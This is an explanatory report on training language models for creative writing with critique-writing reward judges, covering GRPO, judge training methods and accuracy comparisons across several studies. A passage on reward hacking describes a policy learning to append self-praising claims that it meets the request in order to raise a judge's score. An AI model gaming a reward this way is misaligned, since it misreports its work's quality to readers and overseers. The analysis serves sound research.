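# Reinforcement learning of creative writing with judges that write critiques

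## What is being trained, and why is the reward hard to define?

Reinforcement learning of creative writing is a late stage in training a large language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. The model writes several stories for one prompt, a second model (or a copy of the first) scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the first model's parameters to make texts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers tuned the first chat assistants in roughly this way. Since 2025, groups at Alibaba, Moonshot AI and elsewhere have applied the method to fiction and other literary prose, often using a language model judge that writes a critique of the texts before giving a verdict.

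Reinforcement learning usually comes after other stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate example answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on these methods, explains that SFT corrects the model token by token towards one particular response, while reinforcement learning grades the response as a whole and can also use bad responses to teach the model what to avoid. This is useful for stories because nobody has to write the ideal story for the model to copy, as long as somebody can tell a better story from a worse one.

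In this report, the policy is the model being trained. A rollout is a text that the policy writes for a prompt during training, and a group is several rollouts for the same prompt. The reward is the number that training is meant to increase, and a reward model is any model that computes the reward from a text or a pair of texts.

### One training step

Suppose the prompt is to write the opening of a story about a woman who returns to her childhood home. The policy writes four openings, and a reward model scores them 9, 7, 7 and 1 out of 10. The training algorithm must then determine which openings to make more likely, and by how much.

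Many of the systems for creative writing use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close relative of it. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced the algorithm, for mathematics, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO computes an advantage for each rollout, a measure of how much better it did than the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

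Here $R_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. For the four openings, the mean reward is 6 and the standard deviation is 3.

| Rollout | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | +3 | +1.00 |
| 2 | 7 | +1 | +0.33 |
| 3 | 7 | +1 | +0.33 |
| 4 | 1 | −5 | −1.67 |

The algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make the first opening more probable and the fourth much less probable, each in proportion to its advantage. To keep the step small, it stops pushing a token's probability once that probability has moved far enough in the intended direction, and it applies a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from a frozen earlier copy of itself. The process then repeats with the next prompt. Real groups are larger than four. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question.

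Openings 2 and 3 got positive advantages only because opening 4 scored so low. If the other three openings had all scored 9, a 7 would have received a negative advantage. GRPO also assigns the same +1.00 advantage to every token of the first opening, from its best sentence to its weakest, so the policy has to learn over many prompts which features tend to go with high rewards.

If the reward model had scored the openings 7.3, 7.1, 7.1 and 6.5, dividing by the standard deviation would have produced exactly the advantages in the table. Four openings that the reward model could hardly tell apart would therefore change the policy as much as four of clearly different quality. Lambert discusses this objection for questions with right answers, where the division inflates the advantages on questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Some researchers drop the division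 for this reason, but the model then learns less from hard questions on which only one attempt in many succeeds. The distortion seems more serious for stories, because a gap of 0.2 points between two openings may be only noise.

### Why a story has no answer key

For a mathematics problem, the reward can be a rule. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an Alibaba paper on training a model to write, gives the simplest version, which is +1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the known answer and −1 otherwise. For code, the reward can come from tests. For the model described in *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), Moonshot AI collected programming problems from GitHub together with unit tests, which are short programs that check whether other code behaves as it should. The company could run more than 10,000 isolated test environments at once. A program that doesn't work fails its tests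 however fluent it is, so the reward doesn't depend on a reader's opinion.

A program can check some parts of a story, such as its word count or whether it includes a phrase the prompt demanded, and the Kimi Team used a code interpreter for constraints of that sort. But readers care about other things, such as whether the characters are convincing and whether the ending works. Older automatic measures, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the word sequences that a text shares with a reference answer. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rewarding Creativity* that this overlap misses coherence and originality, and an original story will naturally share little with any reference answer. Human readers remain the best standard, but they are slow and expensive, and they often disagree.

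Disagreement between readers matters more than the expense. Jia and colleagues describe a spectrum that runs from mathematics and code, through exam questions with looser answers, to creative writing, where quality is a matter of preference. If two careful readers prefer different openings, there is no fact that a better checker could use to settle the question. A reward can at most estimate which opening readers, or some chosen set of readers, would tend to prefer.

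### A score or a critique

The usual way to build such an estimate starts from preference pairs. A preference pair consists of two texts for one prompt and a label saying which of them was the better one in a reader's view. Developers then train a scalar reward model, which outputs one score per text and no explanation. (Some papers call it discriminative.) The standard method rests on the Bradley-Terry model of choice. If texts $i$ and $j$ have scores $r_i$ and $r_j$, the probability that a reader prefers $i$ is

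$$P(i > j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Take an invented pair of openings for the prompt about the woman and her old house.

> A. The house stood silent, a monument to forgotten memories. As Elena stepped inside, a thousand emotions washed over her like a gentle tide.

> B. The new owners had kept her father's doorbell. Elena rang it twice before she remembered that she had only come to read the meter.

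A scalar reward model might score A at 0.4 and B at 1.2. The formula converts the difference of 0.8 into a 69% chance that a reader prefers B. Adding 10 to both scores would not change this probability, so a score of 1.2 doesn't mean that B is good in any absolute sense. During the reward model's own training, the penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the reader's actual choice. Here it is about 0.37 if the reader chose B and about 1.17 if the reader chose A. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores come to reflect whatever best predicts readers' choices, which may include length as well as wit.

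A generative reward model (GenRM) is a language model that writes out its judgement. Given the same pair, it might produce this:

> The prompt is about a return, so the opening should make this house distinctive and give the visit some tension. A names strong feelings that nothing in the scene has caused, and its tide image would fit any story. B evokes the past through a single object, then overturns our idea of why she has come, but it gives little sense of the place. A: 4. B: 8.

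A program reads the last two numbers and passes them to the training algorithm. The policy never receives the remark about the tide, so the critique can affect training only by changing those numbers.

The example uses pairwise judging, which decides which of two texts is better. A pointwise judge scores each text separately. Pairwise judging is closer to how readers compare stories, but GRPO needs a reward for every rollout, so the designer has to choose a reference text to compare each rollout with. The order of the two texts can also distort the verdict, because many language models show position bias, a tendency to prefer the text that comes first, or second, whatever its quality. A well-known judging prompt that Lambert reprints includes instructions to give an explanation before the verdict and to ignore the order and length of the answers.

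### What the critique might add, and what might go wrong

A ghost story and a wedding toast call for different virtues, and a judge that writes critiques can state the relevant criteria before it compares the texts. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this helps in judging chat answers. On a set of difficult comparisons, GPT-4o scored 76.1 with no stated criteria and 75.9 with criteria it wrote itself, while a weaker model, Gemma-2-27B, improved from 59.1 to 64.0. When the researchers kept only the criteria that had led to correct verdicts, which required knowing the right answers, the scores rose to 77.8 and 68.0. The benefit therefore depends on the judge writing good criteria, which the researchers took as a reason to train for that skill.

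People can also inspect a critique. If the reward rises while the stories get worse, a developer can read what the judge has been praising, which a bare score of 1.2 doesn't show. It is less clear how far to trust the stated reasons. Liu and colleagues noticed that when they put the correct verdict into the prompt, the judge sometimes cut the critique short, especially on reasoning tasks, so a model can evidently reach a verdict without relying on its critique.

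A scalar reward model always gives the same text the same score, so running it again is pointless. A generative judge with some randomness in its sampling writes a different critique on each run. One critique might mark opening B down as flippant and praise A's atmosphere. Liu and colleagues use these repeated runs as votes, adding up the scores and shuffling the order of the texts each time to counter position bias. If the errors of separate runs are partly independent, the total is more reliable than any single score. It also makes finer distinctions than one mark from 1 to 10. Lambert notes that other practitioners commonly turn the randomness off to get steadier ratings, which rules out voting this way. He adds that generative reward models tend to score below existing ones on standard tests of reward models.

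The main worry is reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving what it is meant to measure. Any reward model only approximates readers' judgments, and training exploits the cases where the two differ. Jia and colleagues give an example from creative writing, a text that ends with a long explanation of how perfectly it meets the request, even when it does not.

This can happen without any intent to deceive. Suppose four openings are equally good, but one happens to end with a note about its own subtle treatment of grief. If the judge gives that one 8 and the others 6, its advantage under GRPO is +1.73, the largest possible in a group of four. The policy becomes a little more likely to add such notes, so more of them appear in later groups, and each one that scores above its group's average reinforces the behavior.

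Having the judge write a critique could help or hurt here. The judge might remark that the closing note about grief adds nothing and mark the text down, which a scalar model could do only if its training pairs had happened to teach it. But the judge may also take its reasons for a high score from the text itself, including the note about grief. The policy would then learn what sways the judge, and its prose could drift far from what readers enjoy while the critiques still sounded sensible.

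### How the idea reached creative writing

Language models first served as judges in evaluations, where they compared the answers of rival chat assistants. Developers then began to use these verdicts as training data. In April 2025, Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University published self-principled critique tuning, which uses reinforcement learning to train a judge to write criteria for each query, then a critique, then a score for each response. They designed it for general queries, not specifically for fiction.

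In mid-2025, *Writing-Zero* (Jia and colleagues) narrowed the approach to writing tasks and to comparing pairs of texts. It used the resulting judge to train a policy directly from a pretrained model, without supervised fine-tuning. Moonshot AI's report on *Kimi K2*, dated 28 July 2025, applied the approach to a general-purpose model of about a trillion parameters. The model compares pairs of its own outputs against written rubrics (lists of criteria) for creative writing and open-ended questions, while the reward for code and mathematics comes from tests and known answers.

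In January 2026 Li and colleagues, also at Alibaba, turned to longer narrative. Their policy continues an existing story from character profiles, the plot so far and an outline of what should happen next. Professional screenwriters provided the human labels for the judge by choosing the better continuation in more than 4,000 pairs. They gave no reasons, so the researchers had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write them.

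## How is a judge that writes critiques trained?

A scalar reward model can be trained on preference pairs alone, each recording which of two texts a reader chose. A judge that writes critiques also has to learn what a good critique looks like, and preference pairs contain no critiques. The groups that build these judges have mostly taken example critiques from a stronger language model.

The usual method is Liu and colleagues' self-principled critique tuning, which Jia and colleagues describe as two phases. First, the judge learns by imitating critiques that another model wrote, which researchers call distillation. Then reinforcement learning rewards the judge whenever its verdict matches a reader's recorded preference. The second phase is possible because a program can easily check for this match, whereas writing has no comparable answer to check against.

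Jia's team, part of Alibaba's Quark group, built its judge on Qwen3-32B-Base, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters. Self-principled critique tuning can train a judge to score one text or several at once, but the team found that always comparing exactly two texts made training simpler and the comparisons more accurate.

### What the judge writes

The Writing-Zero judge follows a long prompt with fixed steps. It classifies the request (creative writing is one of eight categories, alongside code and mathematics), writes criteria for that request, compares the two texts, assigns weights that add up to 100%, and computes a weighted average for each text. The output ends with two scores between 0 and 10, which may be decimals.

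The prompt also supplies four general criteria: following instructions, usefulness, relevance and harmlessness. None of them concerns prose, character or plot, so the judge can only assess literary quality through the criteria it writes itself and the weights it gives them. Here is how the arithmetic might work for the two openings about Elena from the previous section, with invented scores.

| Criterion | Weight | Opening A | Opening B |
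|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 20% | 9 | 9 |
| Usefulness | 10% | 6 | 7 |
| Relevance | 10% | 8 | 8 |
| Harmlessness | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| Tension in the scene (specific) | 25% | 3 | 8 |
| Distinctive detail (specific) | 25% | 2 | 8 |
| **Weighted average** | | **5.45** | **8.30** |

If the judge had instead given the two specific criteria 10% each and spread the other 80% over the general ones in the same proportions, the averages would be 7.22 and 8.48. B would still win, but its lead would drop from 2.85 points to 1.26, even though the judge's opinion of every feature is unchanged. The judge is prompted to give the weights after the comparison, so a judge that already leans towards B can choose weights that favour B.

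The storytelling judge from the other Alibaba group is part of a system called Reinforcement Learning for Creative Storytelling (RLCS). Li and colleagues wrote a more literary prompt for the models that label its story pairs. Each model must first identify the core dramatic purpose of the requested scene, then derive criteria from it. The general criteria are also about stories: whether the plot follows the outline, the characters stay in character, the story makes sense, and the pace is right.

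*UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), from Baidu and two universities, describes a judge called AC-GenRM (AC stands for adaptive criteria) that writes five criteria from the prompt alone, whereas the Writing-Zero judge is given both responses before it writes its criteria. For a blessing at the wedding of a friend's daughter, AC-GenRM listed emotional resonance, creativity, conciseness, cultural appropriateness and beauty of language, and described what earns each score band from 1–2 to 9–10.

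Writing the criteria before reading the texts makes it harder for the judge to invent a standard that happens to favor one of them. But the criteria will then miss strengths that nobody would have thought to ask for. For example, criteria for a story about a woman returning to her childhood home probably wouldn't include the surprise that she is there to read the meter.

### Borrowed reasons

Jia and colleagues started with about 200,000 in-house preference pairs, of which 30,000 concerned writing. They trained a scalar reward model on the full set and used it to rescore the writing pairs. Then they kept only the pairs in which the preferred text scored high and far above the other, which left about 10,000.

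The filter probably removes many careless labels, but it also removes pairs in which readers preferred a text that the scalar model did not score higher. The critique-writing judge is supposed to improve on scalar models, yet it learns from examples where a scalar model's scores already match the label.

The team drew 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs and wrote two prompts for each, one with the preferred text first and one with it second. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote criteria and a critique for all 2,000 prompts. The team discarded every pair where Claude chose the wrong text in either order, then fine-tuned the base model on the remaining 500 pairs (1,000 examples counting both orders) for one pass through the data.

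Claude did better than chance, since random guessing would get a pair right in both orders a quarter of the time. It still failed on half of the pairs, even though the label and the scalar model had clearly agreed on them.

Li and colleagues ran the same procedure on the screenwriters' pairs, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the teacher. Gemini judged each pair of story continuations in both orders, and they kept an example only if both verdicts matched the screenwriter's choice. This left about 1,400 of more than 4,000 examples, or roughly 35%, which is not far above the 25% expected from random guessing. If Gemini's two verdicts on a pair were independent, a 35% rate would mean each was right about 59% of the time. That is close to the 60% accuracy Li and colleagues measured for Gemini on a separate set of screenwriters' choices.

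So the borrowed critiques have a bias that the filter can't remove. They explain only the choices on which the strong model and the human readers agreed. If a screenwriter preferred a continuation that Gemini thought worse, the imitation data contains no argument for the screenwriter's choice, and those may be the cases where a judge could learn most from professional taste. The filter also checks only the verdict, so a critique stays in even if Claude prefers the right essay for a quality it doesn't have.

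The AC-GenRM judge is trained entirely by imitation, without reinforcement learning. Its preference data consists of 43,000 pairs from LitBench, a public collection of story comparisons, and 6,000 pairs of short Chinese greetings. For the criteria, Wei and colleagues say they fine-tuned the model on "a high-quality critique dataset", but they don't say in their description of the method who or what wrote it.

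### Rewarding the right verdict

After the imitation phase, the Writing-Zero judge trains with GRPO, the same algorithm that later trains the writer. The judge is now the policy, and a rollout is a critique with its two scores. The judge writes a group of critiques for one pair of texts, and a rule rewards each one. With $S_c$ as the score for the text that the reader chose and $S_r$ as the score for the rejected text, the accuracy reward is

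$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S_c - S_r \ge 2 \\ (S_c - S_r)/2 & \text{if } 0 < S_c - S_r < 2 \\ 0 & \text{if } S_c = S_r \\ -1 & \text{if } S_c < S_r \end{cases}$$

A separate format reward gives +1 if both scores lie between 0 and 10 and −1 otherwise.

If the reader chose B, the first set of weights in the Elena example earns the full reward, because the lead of 2.85 exceeds the margin of 2. The second set earns 0.63. Jia and colleagues added the margin because the judge found it hard to separate texts that differ only in subtle ways, and the scaling rewards it for scoring such texts further apart.

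But the rule rewards a correct verdict more as the gap between the two scores widens, up to a gap of 2 points, and penalizes a wrong verdict by 1 whatever the gap. If the judge has a probability $p$ of being right and sets a gap $g$ of at most 2, its expected reward is $p\,g/2 - (1-p)$, which rises with $g$ however small $p$ is. A judge that is only 55% sure should therefore still declare a gap of 2, so the size of a gap is little evidence of how much better one text is. This does limited harm in Writing-Zero, because the writer's reward depends only on which text scored higher.

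The team also skipped every pair on which all the critiques in the group were right or all were wrong, since GRPO learns from the contrast between right and wrong critiques. This saved effort early on but later became the bottleneck. As the judge grew more consistent with itself, the share of skipped pairs passed 95%, and the team had to generate critiques for more than twenty pairs to find one it could use. Jia and colleagues therefore stopped the training early. Accuracy on the test pairs had not clearly levelled off, and they think the judge they went on to use was probably worse than it could have been.

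They don't discuss whether the judge's unanimous verdicts on the skipped pairs were mostly right or mostly wrong. If they were mostly right, the filtered data had become too easy for the judge. If they were mostly wrong, the judge had settled into preferences that the method could no longer correct, because the algorithm has nothing to reinforce when every verdict in a group is wrong.

### Hard pairs, easy pairs and entropy weights

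For the storytelling judge, Li and colleagues moved the screenwriters' pairs that Gemini had failed on into the reinforcement learning phase. This is sensible because these pairs have no critique for the judge to imitate, but the judge can still be rewarded for reaching the screenwriter's choice by any reasoning.

Professional labels are expensive, so the team also made synthetic ones. Several strong models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, judged new story pairs in both orders, and a pair went into the training set only if all the verdicts agreed. The result is an odd mix of hard pairs labeled by professionals, which a strong model had judged wrongly, and easy pairs on which all the strong models agreed.

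The judge earns a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Li and colleagues multiply this reward by a weight that depends on how confident the judge was. They measure confidence by entropy, which is low when the judge puts most of its probability on one next token. They combine the entropies of a critique's tokens into one number and compare it with the batch median.

| | Wrong verdict | Right verdict |
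|---|---|---|
| Entropy above the median (unsure) | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Entropy at or below the median (confident) | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The researchers want training to strongly correct confident mistakes, because these suggest a systematic misconception, and to reinforce correct verdicts that the judge reached almost by luck. They give the lowest weight to verdicts that are both confident and correct so that the judge does not overfit to what it already knows.

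The weights also favor less predictable critiques, whether the judge is right or wrong. Suppose a group has four critiques that all reach the right verdict, two of them confident and two unsure. The confident ones get a reward of 0.5 each and the unsure ones 1.5 each, so the mean is 1.0. GRPO subtracts this mean, which gives the confident critiques an advantage of −0.5, and the training step makes them less likely even though they were right. Among critiques that reach the wrong verdict, the unsure ones get a smaller penalty than the confident ones (−1.0 against −1.5).

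Li and colleagues report that the entropy of their largest judge, which has 32 billion parameters, rose steadily during training, and they credit the weights with keeping it exploring. But the weights would mathematically raise entropy whether or not the exploration was useful. They compared the entropy weights with uniform weights only for the writer, where the entropy weights gave a steadier reward during training and led to stories that people preferred. Neither result shows that the weights made a better judge. They did test the group size on the judge. Its accuracy improved as the group grew from 4 critiques to 16, but most of the gain came by 8, the size they adopted.

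### Whose taste did the storytelling judge learn?

The paper describes its training data inconsistently. According to the main text, about 1,400 of the screenwriters' pairs are used for imitation, and the rest, roughly 2,600 or more, are used for reinforcement learning alongside the synthetic pairs. But the appendix on preference data says that the data for the judge, and for the scalar models it is compared with, came from "machine annotations" by models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. A few lines later, human judgments appear, but only in the imitation phase, and the synthetic pairs are used for reinforcement learning. In the pseudocode, however, reinforcement learning draws its examples from the imitation set.

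These versions describe quite different judges. According to the main text, the judge trained on more than 4,000 choices by professional screenwriters, including all those where Gemini had chosen differently or given inconsistent answers. If only the 1,400 filtered pairs carried human labels, then every human label it trained on matched Gemini's choice, and the rest of its labels came from models.

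The main text gives the more detailed account, which may well be the accurate one, and the appendix may be left over from an earlier design. But Li and colleagues present the judge as aligned with human taste, and the appendix makes it unclear how much human taste went into it. The test set doesn't have this problem, since they report that screenwriters labelled all 500 of its pairs.

### Keeping the order of the texts out of the verdict

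A judge can develop position bias even when its training data is balanced. Jia and colleagues found that Claude gave the higher score to the first text about 60% of the time. They kept only the pairs that Claude got right in both orders, so the imitation data contained exactly as many wins for the first position as for the second. The judge trained on this data still had a clear position bias, but toward the second text.

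Reinforcement learning mostly removed this position bias. Since the training pairs appeared in both orders, always favoring one position brought no reward on average, and the share of verdicts for the first text drifted towards 50%. The share still swung from batch to batch, and training alone didn't reduce the swings, so the team rescaled the advantages of correct verdicts according to the balance in the current batch. If 60 of 100 verdicts favored the first text, the advantage of a correct verdict was multiplied by 40/50, or 0.8, when it favored the first text and by 60/50, or 1.2, when it favored the second. The swings became visibly smaller.

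For the storytelling judge, Li and colleagues keep only the Gemini critiques and synthetic labels that hold up when the two texts are swapped, and they describe no further correction during reinforcement learning. Wei and colleagues use the simplest method, randomly swapping the two texts half the time while AC-GenRM trains. The results from Writing-Zero are a reason for some caution about both approaches, because its judge was biased even though its training data was balanced. However, that judge had imitated only 1,000 examples when the bias appeared, whereas AC-GenRM trained on nearly fifty times as many pairs.

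### Rewarding the reasons as well

All the reinforcement learning described so far rewards the judge only for its verdict, not for its critique. This is reasonable in mathematics, where a bad derivation seldom ends in the right number. But a judge comparing two texts has only two possible answers, so it can write worthless critiques and still be right half the time. If it correctly prefers opening B but its reason is that "Elena's grief is movingly described", when it isn't, it gets the same reward as it would for a perceptive critique, and training makes both kinds of critique more likely.

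In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) from Tsinghua University and Tencent tried to close this gap with human-written critiques. Their 60,000 general-purpose preference pairs covered code, mathematics, safety and writing (including LitBench). Only 12,000, from the public dataset HelpSteer3, came with a human critique, and the other 48,000 had just a label.

The method adds two helper models, which the researchers use only during training. To prepare them, the Alibaba model Qwen3.7-Max turns each human critique into a short list of points that a sound critique of that pair should make. The first helper learns to produce such a list from the prompt and the two texts, without seeing the human critique. The other learns to check a critique by the judge against the list and to mark each point as matched, missing or incorrect. If $m$, $u$ and $e$ are the numbers of points with each mark,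 the critique's score is

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A list for the Elena openings might contain four points: B overturns our idea of why she has come, A names feelings that nothing has caused, A's tide image would fit any story, and B gives little sense of place. Suppose a critique makes the points about Elena's reason for coming and the tide, omits the one about place, and contradicts the one about feelings by saying that A prepares its emotions carefully. Then $m = 2$, $u = 1$ and $e = 1$. An error lowers the score more than an omission does, and the score here is 4/7, or 0.57.

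The judge's reward is −1 for output in an invalid format, 0 for a wrong verdict, and $1 + \lambda q$ for a right one, where $\lambda$ sets how much the reasons count. A good argument for the wrong text therefore earns nothing. The researchers chose this because they expected a judge that could earn points for its reasons alone to start gaming that part of the reward.

EnGRICH also handles the groups that Writing-Zero skipped, in which every critique reaches the wrong verdict. It picks one of these critiques at random and asks the judge to revise it, showing the judge the list of points and the marks but not the correct answer. If the revision reaches the right verdict, it replaces the original, so the group contains both right and wrong critiques for the judge to learn from.

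For the 48,000 pairs without human critiques, which make up four fifths of the data, the first helper has to predict what people would have said. Its training continues alongside the judge's, and it is rewarded more when its lists give higher scores to critiques with the right verdict than to critiques with the wrong one. The standard for good reasons on these pairs is therefore extrapolated from human critiques and corrected using the right verdicts.

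Rewarding the judge for its reasons does seem to improve them. The researchers tested a judge built on Google's Gemma 3 12B on HelpSteer3 pairs and counted how often a correct verdict came with an unreliable critique, meaning one that agreed with at most half of the core arguments in the human critique. The share was 25.8% without the reward for reasons and 17.1% with it. GPT-5.5 compared the judge's critiques with the human ones. Some improvement was to be expected, because the training rewards something close to agreement with human critiques.

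The judges differ, then, in who supplied the reasons and in whether anything checks them later.

| Judge | Where the preferences come from | Where the reasons come from | What reinforcement learning rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing-Zero | In-house labels, filtered by a scalar model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the judge itself | The verdict and a wide gap |
| RLCS | Screenwriters and agreement among strong models (accounts differ) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then the judge itself | The verdict, weighted by entropy |
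| AC-GenRM | LitBench and a set of greetings | A critique dataset of unnamed authorship | No reinforcement learning |
| EnGRICH | Public preference datasets | The judge itself, checked against points from human critiques | The verdict and the points covered |

In Writing-Zero and RLCS, the judge starts with reasons borrowed from Claude or Gemini. Reinforcement learning then rewards it only for its verdict, so it may keep or drop their way of arguing. No part of the training tests whether its critiques describe the texts correctly.

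EnGRICH does test this, but against human critiques from a general-purpose dataset, and it measures the quality of the critiques on that dataset, not on stories. The screenwriters at Alibaba wrote detailed reasons for their choices, citing coherence, consistency of character and dramatic impact, but only for the 500 test pairs. The training pairs included only the choice.

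## Is such a judge more accurate, and does a more accurate judge train a better writer?

Li and colleagues also measured their judge's accuracy on the 500 test pairs that came with the screenwriters' reasons. Accuracy is the share of pairs on which a judge prefers the text that the human reader preferred, so random guessing scores 50%. Their judge was much more accurate than scalar reward models, and a ByteDance benchmark seems to support this result. But Alibaba's other group and a Stanford team both found scalar models more accurate than judges that write out their reasons.

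Even if that dispute were settled, a harder one would remain over whether the more accurate judge trains a better writer, which is what developers want from a judge.

### Two results in favor of critiques

Li and colleagues trained judges of three sizes and, for comparison, scalar models of the same sizes. The largest judge, with 32 billion parameters, agreed with the screenwriters on 68.3% of the pairs, compared with 54.1% for the scalar model of that size. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had supplied the judge's example critiques, reached 60.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4 62.0%. With 500 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so the judge's lead over the scalar model is not luck, but its lead over Claude is less certain.

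Model size explains little of this gap. The smallest judge, with 7 billion parameters, scored 64.5%, 10 points above the largest scalar model. The scalar models did surprisingly badly, since 54.1% is barely distinguishable from guessing, and their training labels may be the reason. The paper gives conflicting accounts of where these labels came from, one of which is that models such as Gemini produced them. If so, even a scalar model that matched Gemini's preferences perfectly would agree with the screenwriters only about 60% of the time.

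*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents the ByteDance benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, which was designed so that neither text in a pair wins by being correct or longer. Twenty language models wrote texts in eight genres, an automatic screen discarded those with errors, and 11 trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3. A pair was kept only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better and the scores differed by at least one point. This left 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese ones.

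The headline result is 81.8% for reward models that reason before their verdict, against 52.7% for scalar models. However, the 81.8% is a single model's score on the English pairs alone, while the 52.7% is the mean of four scalar models over both languages.

| Reward model | Output | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning, then verdict | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Reasoning, then verdict | 62.5% | 62.6% |
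| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Reasoning, then verdict | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Score only | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Score only | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| AceMath-7B | Score only | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Score only | 46.8% | 51.2% |

The three reasoning models score 64.6% when averaged in the same way as the scalar models, which cuts the lead over the scalar models from 29 points to 12. Without the best of the three, the average is 58%. All three write out their reasoning, so reasoning alone can't explain why one of them scores 81.8%. The scalar average is also a weak baseline. Nvidia built one of the scalar models, AceMath, to judge mathematics, and its English results match those of the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

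Ying and colleagues also tested 14 general-purpose language models as judges, asking each for a preference and a justification. The models averaged 53.9% accuracy. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 48.1% on the English pairs and 42.0% on the Chinese ones. ByteDance's own Doubao 1.5 Pro, which doesn't reason at length first, scored 68.7% and 62.5%.

The paper emphasizes how unstable the judges are across genres, with scores from 18.2% to 81.8%. Both extremes come from Chinese poetry, where nearly every score is a multiple of one eleventh. The poetry set may therefore have only 11 pairs, in which case the lowest score is 2 correct answers and the highest is 9.

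### Two results against

Jia and colleagues tested their critique-writing judge, Writing-Zero, on 1,036 in-house pairs of cultural and creative writing and 831 pairs of everyday texts, such as messages to friends and social media posts. It scored 57.5% on the first set and 54.8% on the second, while their in-house scalar model scored 64.7% and 62.8%. Two public scalar models, one with 70 billion parameters, did about as well as Writing-Zero, at 54% to 57%. The in-house scalar model's advantage therefore seems to come from its training data rather than the scalar format itself.

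The same public models scored 94% and 95% on RewardBench, a general test that covers chat, reasoning and safety. Evidently, how well a model spots wrong or unsafe answers is a poor predictor of how well it picks the better essay.

The most thorough comparison is *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026). They collected stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts and readers upvote the ones they like. In each pair, the story with clearly more upvotes counts as preferred. Since older stories have had longer to collect votes, they kept a pair only if the winner was posted later. The winner was longer in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

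They trained three kinds of judge on these pairs. The first was an ordinary scalar model. The second was a generative model only in the narrow sense that it answers with one token, "A" or "B", and it writes no critique. The third learned from explanations by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write its reasons before answering. They compared all three with language models that had no special training and gave their reasons before choosing.

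| Judge | Accuracy on LitBench |
|---|---|
| Trained scalar model (best, 8 billion parameters) | 78% |
| Trained, one-token verdict | 78% |
| Trained, written reasons before the verdict | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, untrained | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, untrained | 71.0% |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 70.2% |
| o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3, untrained | 70.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, untrained | 67.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B, untrained | 65.7% |
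| GPT-4.1 mini, untrained | 63.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, untrained | 59.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 58.1% |

Writing reasons lowered the judges' accuracy by about 6 points, a gap well outside the margin of error for 2,480 pairs. The gap shrank when Fein and colleagues scaled the judges up, because those that wrote reasons climbed to 74% while the one-token judges hardly improved. Fein and colleagues think that explicit reasoning adds noise when judging narrative quality. Verdicts were correct about 15 points more often when the explanation discussed the plot, but most other features of the explanations made little difference.

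### Why the results differ

The four studies fall into a pattern once the scalar model's training data stands next to its score.

| Test | Labels in the test | Judges that write reasons | Scalar models | What the scalar models trained on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCS | Screenwriters | 68.3% | 54.1% | Labels largely from other models (accounts differ) |
| WritingPreferenceBench | Trained annotators | 64.6% (mean of 3) | 52.7% (mean of 4) | General-purpose or mathematics data |
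| Writing-Zero | In-house readers | 57.5% | 64.7% | 200,000 in-house pairs |
| LitBench | Reddit votes | 72% | 78% | 43,827 pairs from the same forum |

Scalar models trained on tens of thousands of labels from the same source as the test are more accurate than judges that write critiques. Without such labels, scalar models do little better than chance. A judge that writes critiques can use what its underlying model already knows about stories, which may help most when labels are scarce. This is a guess from four studies that differ in many other ways. Testing it would require giving both kinds of judge the same labels in varying amounts, which none of the studies did.

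Accuracy also depends on more than the number of training pairs. Fein and colleagues trained small scalar models on 395,000 and 1.03 million less carefully filtered pairs, and the models' accuracy levelled off at 65% and 70%. The model trained on the larger set had mostly learned to pick the longer story.

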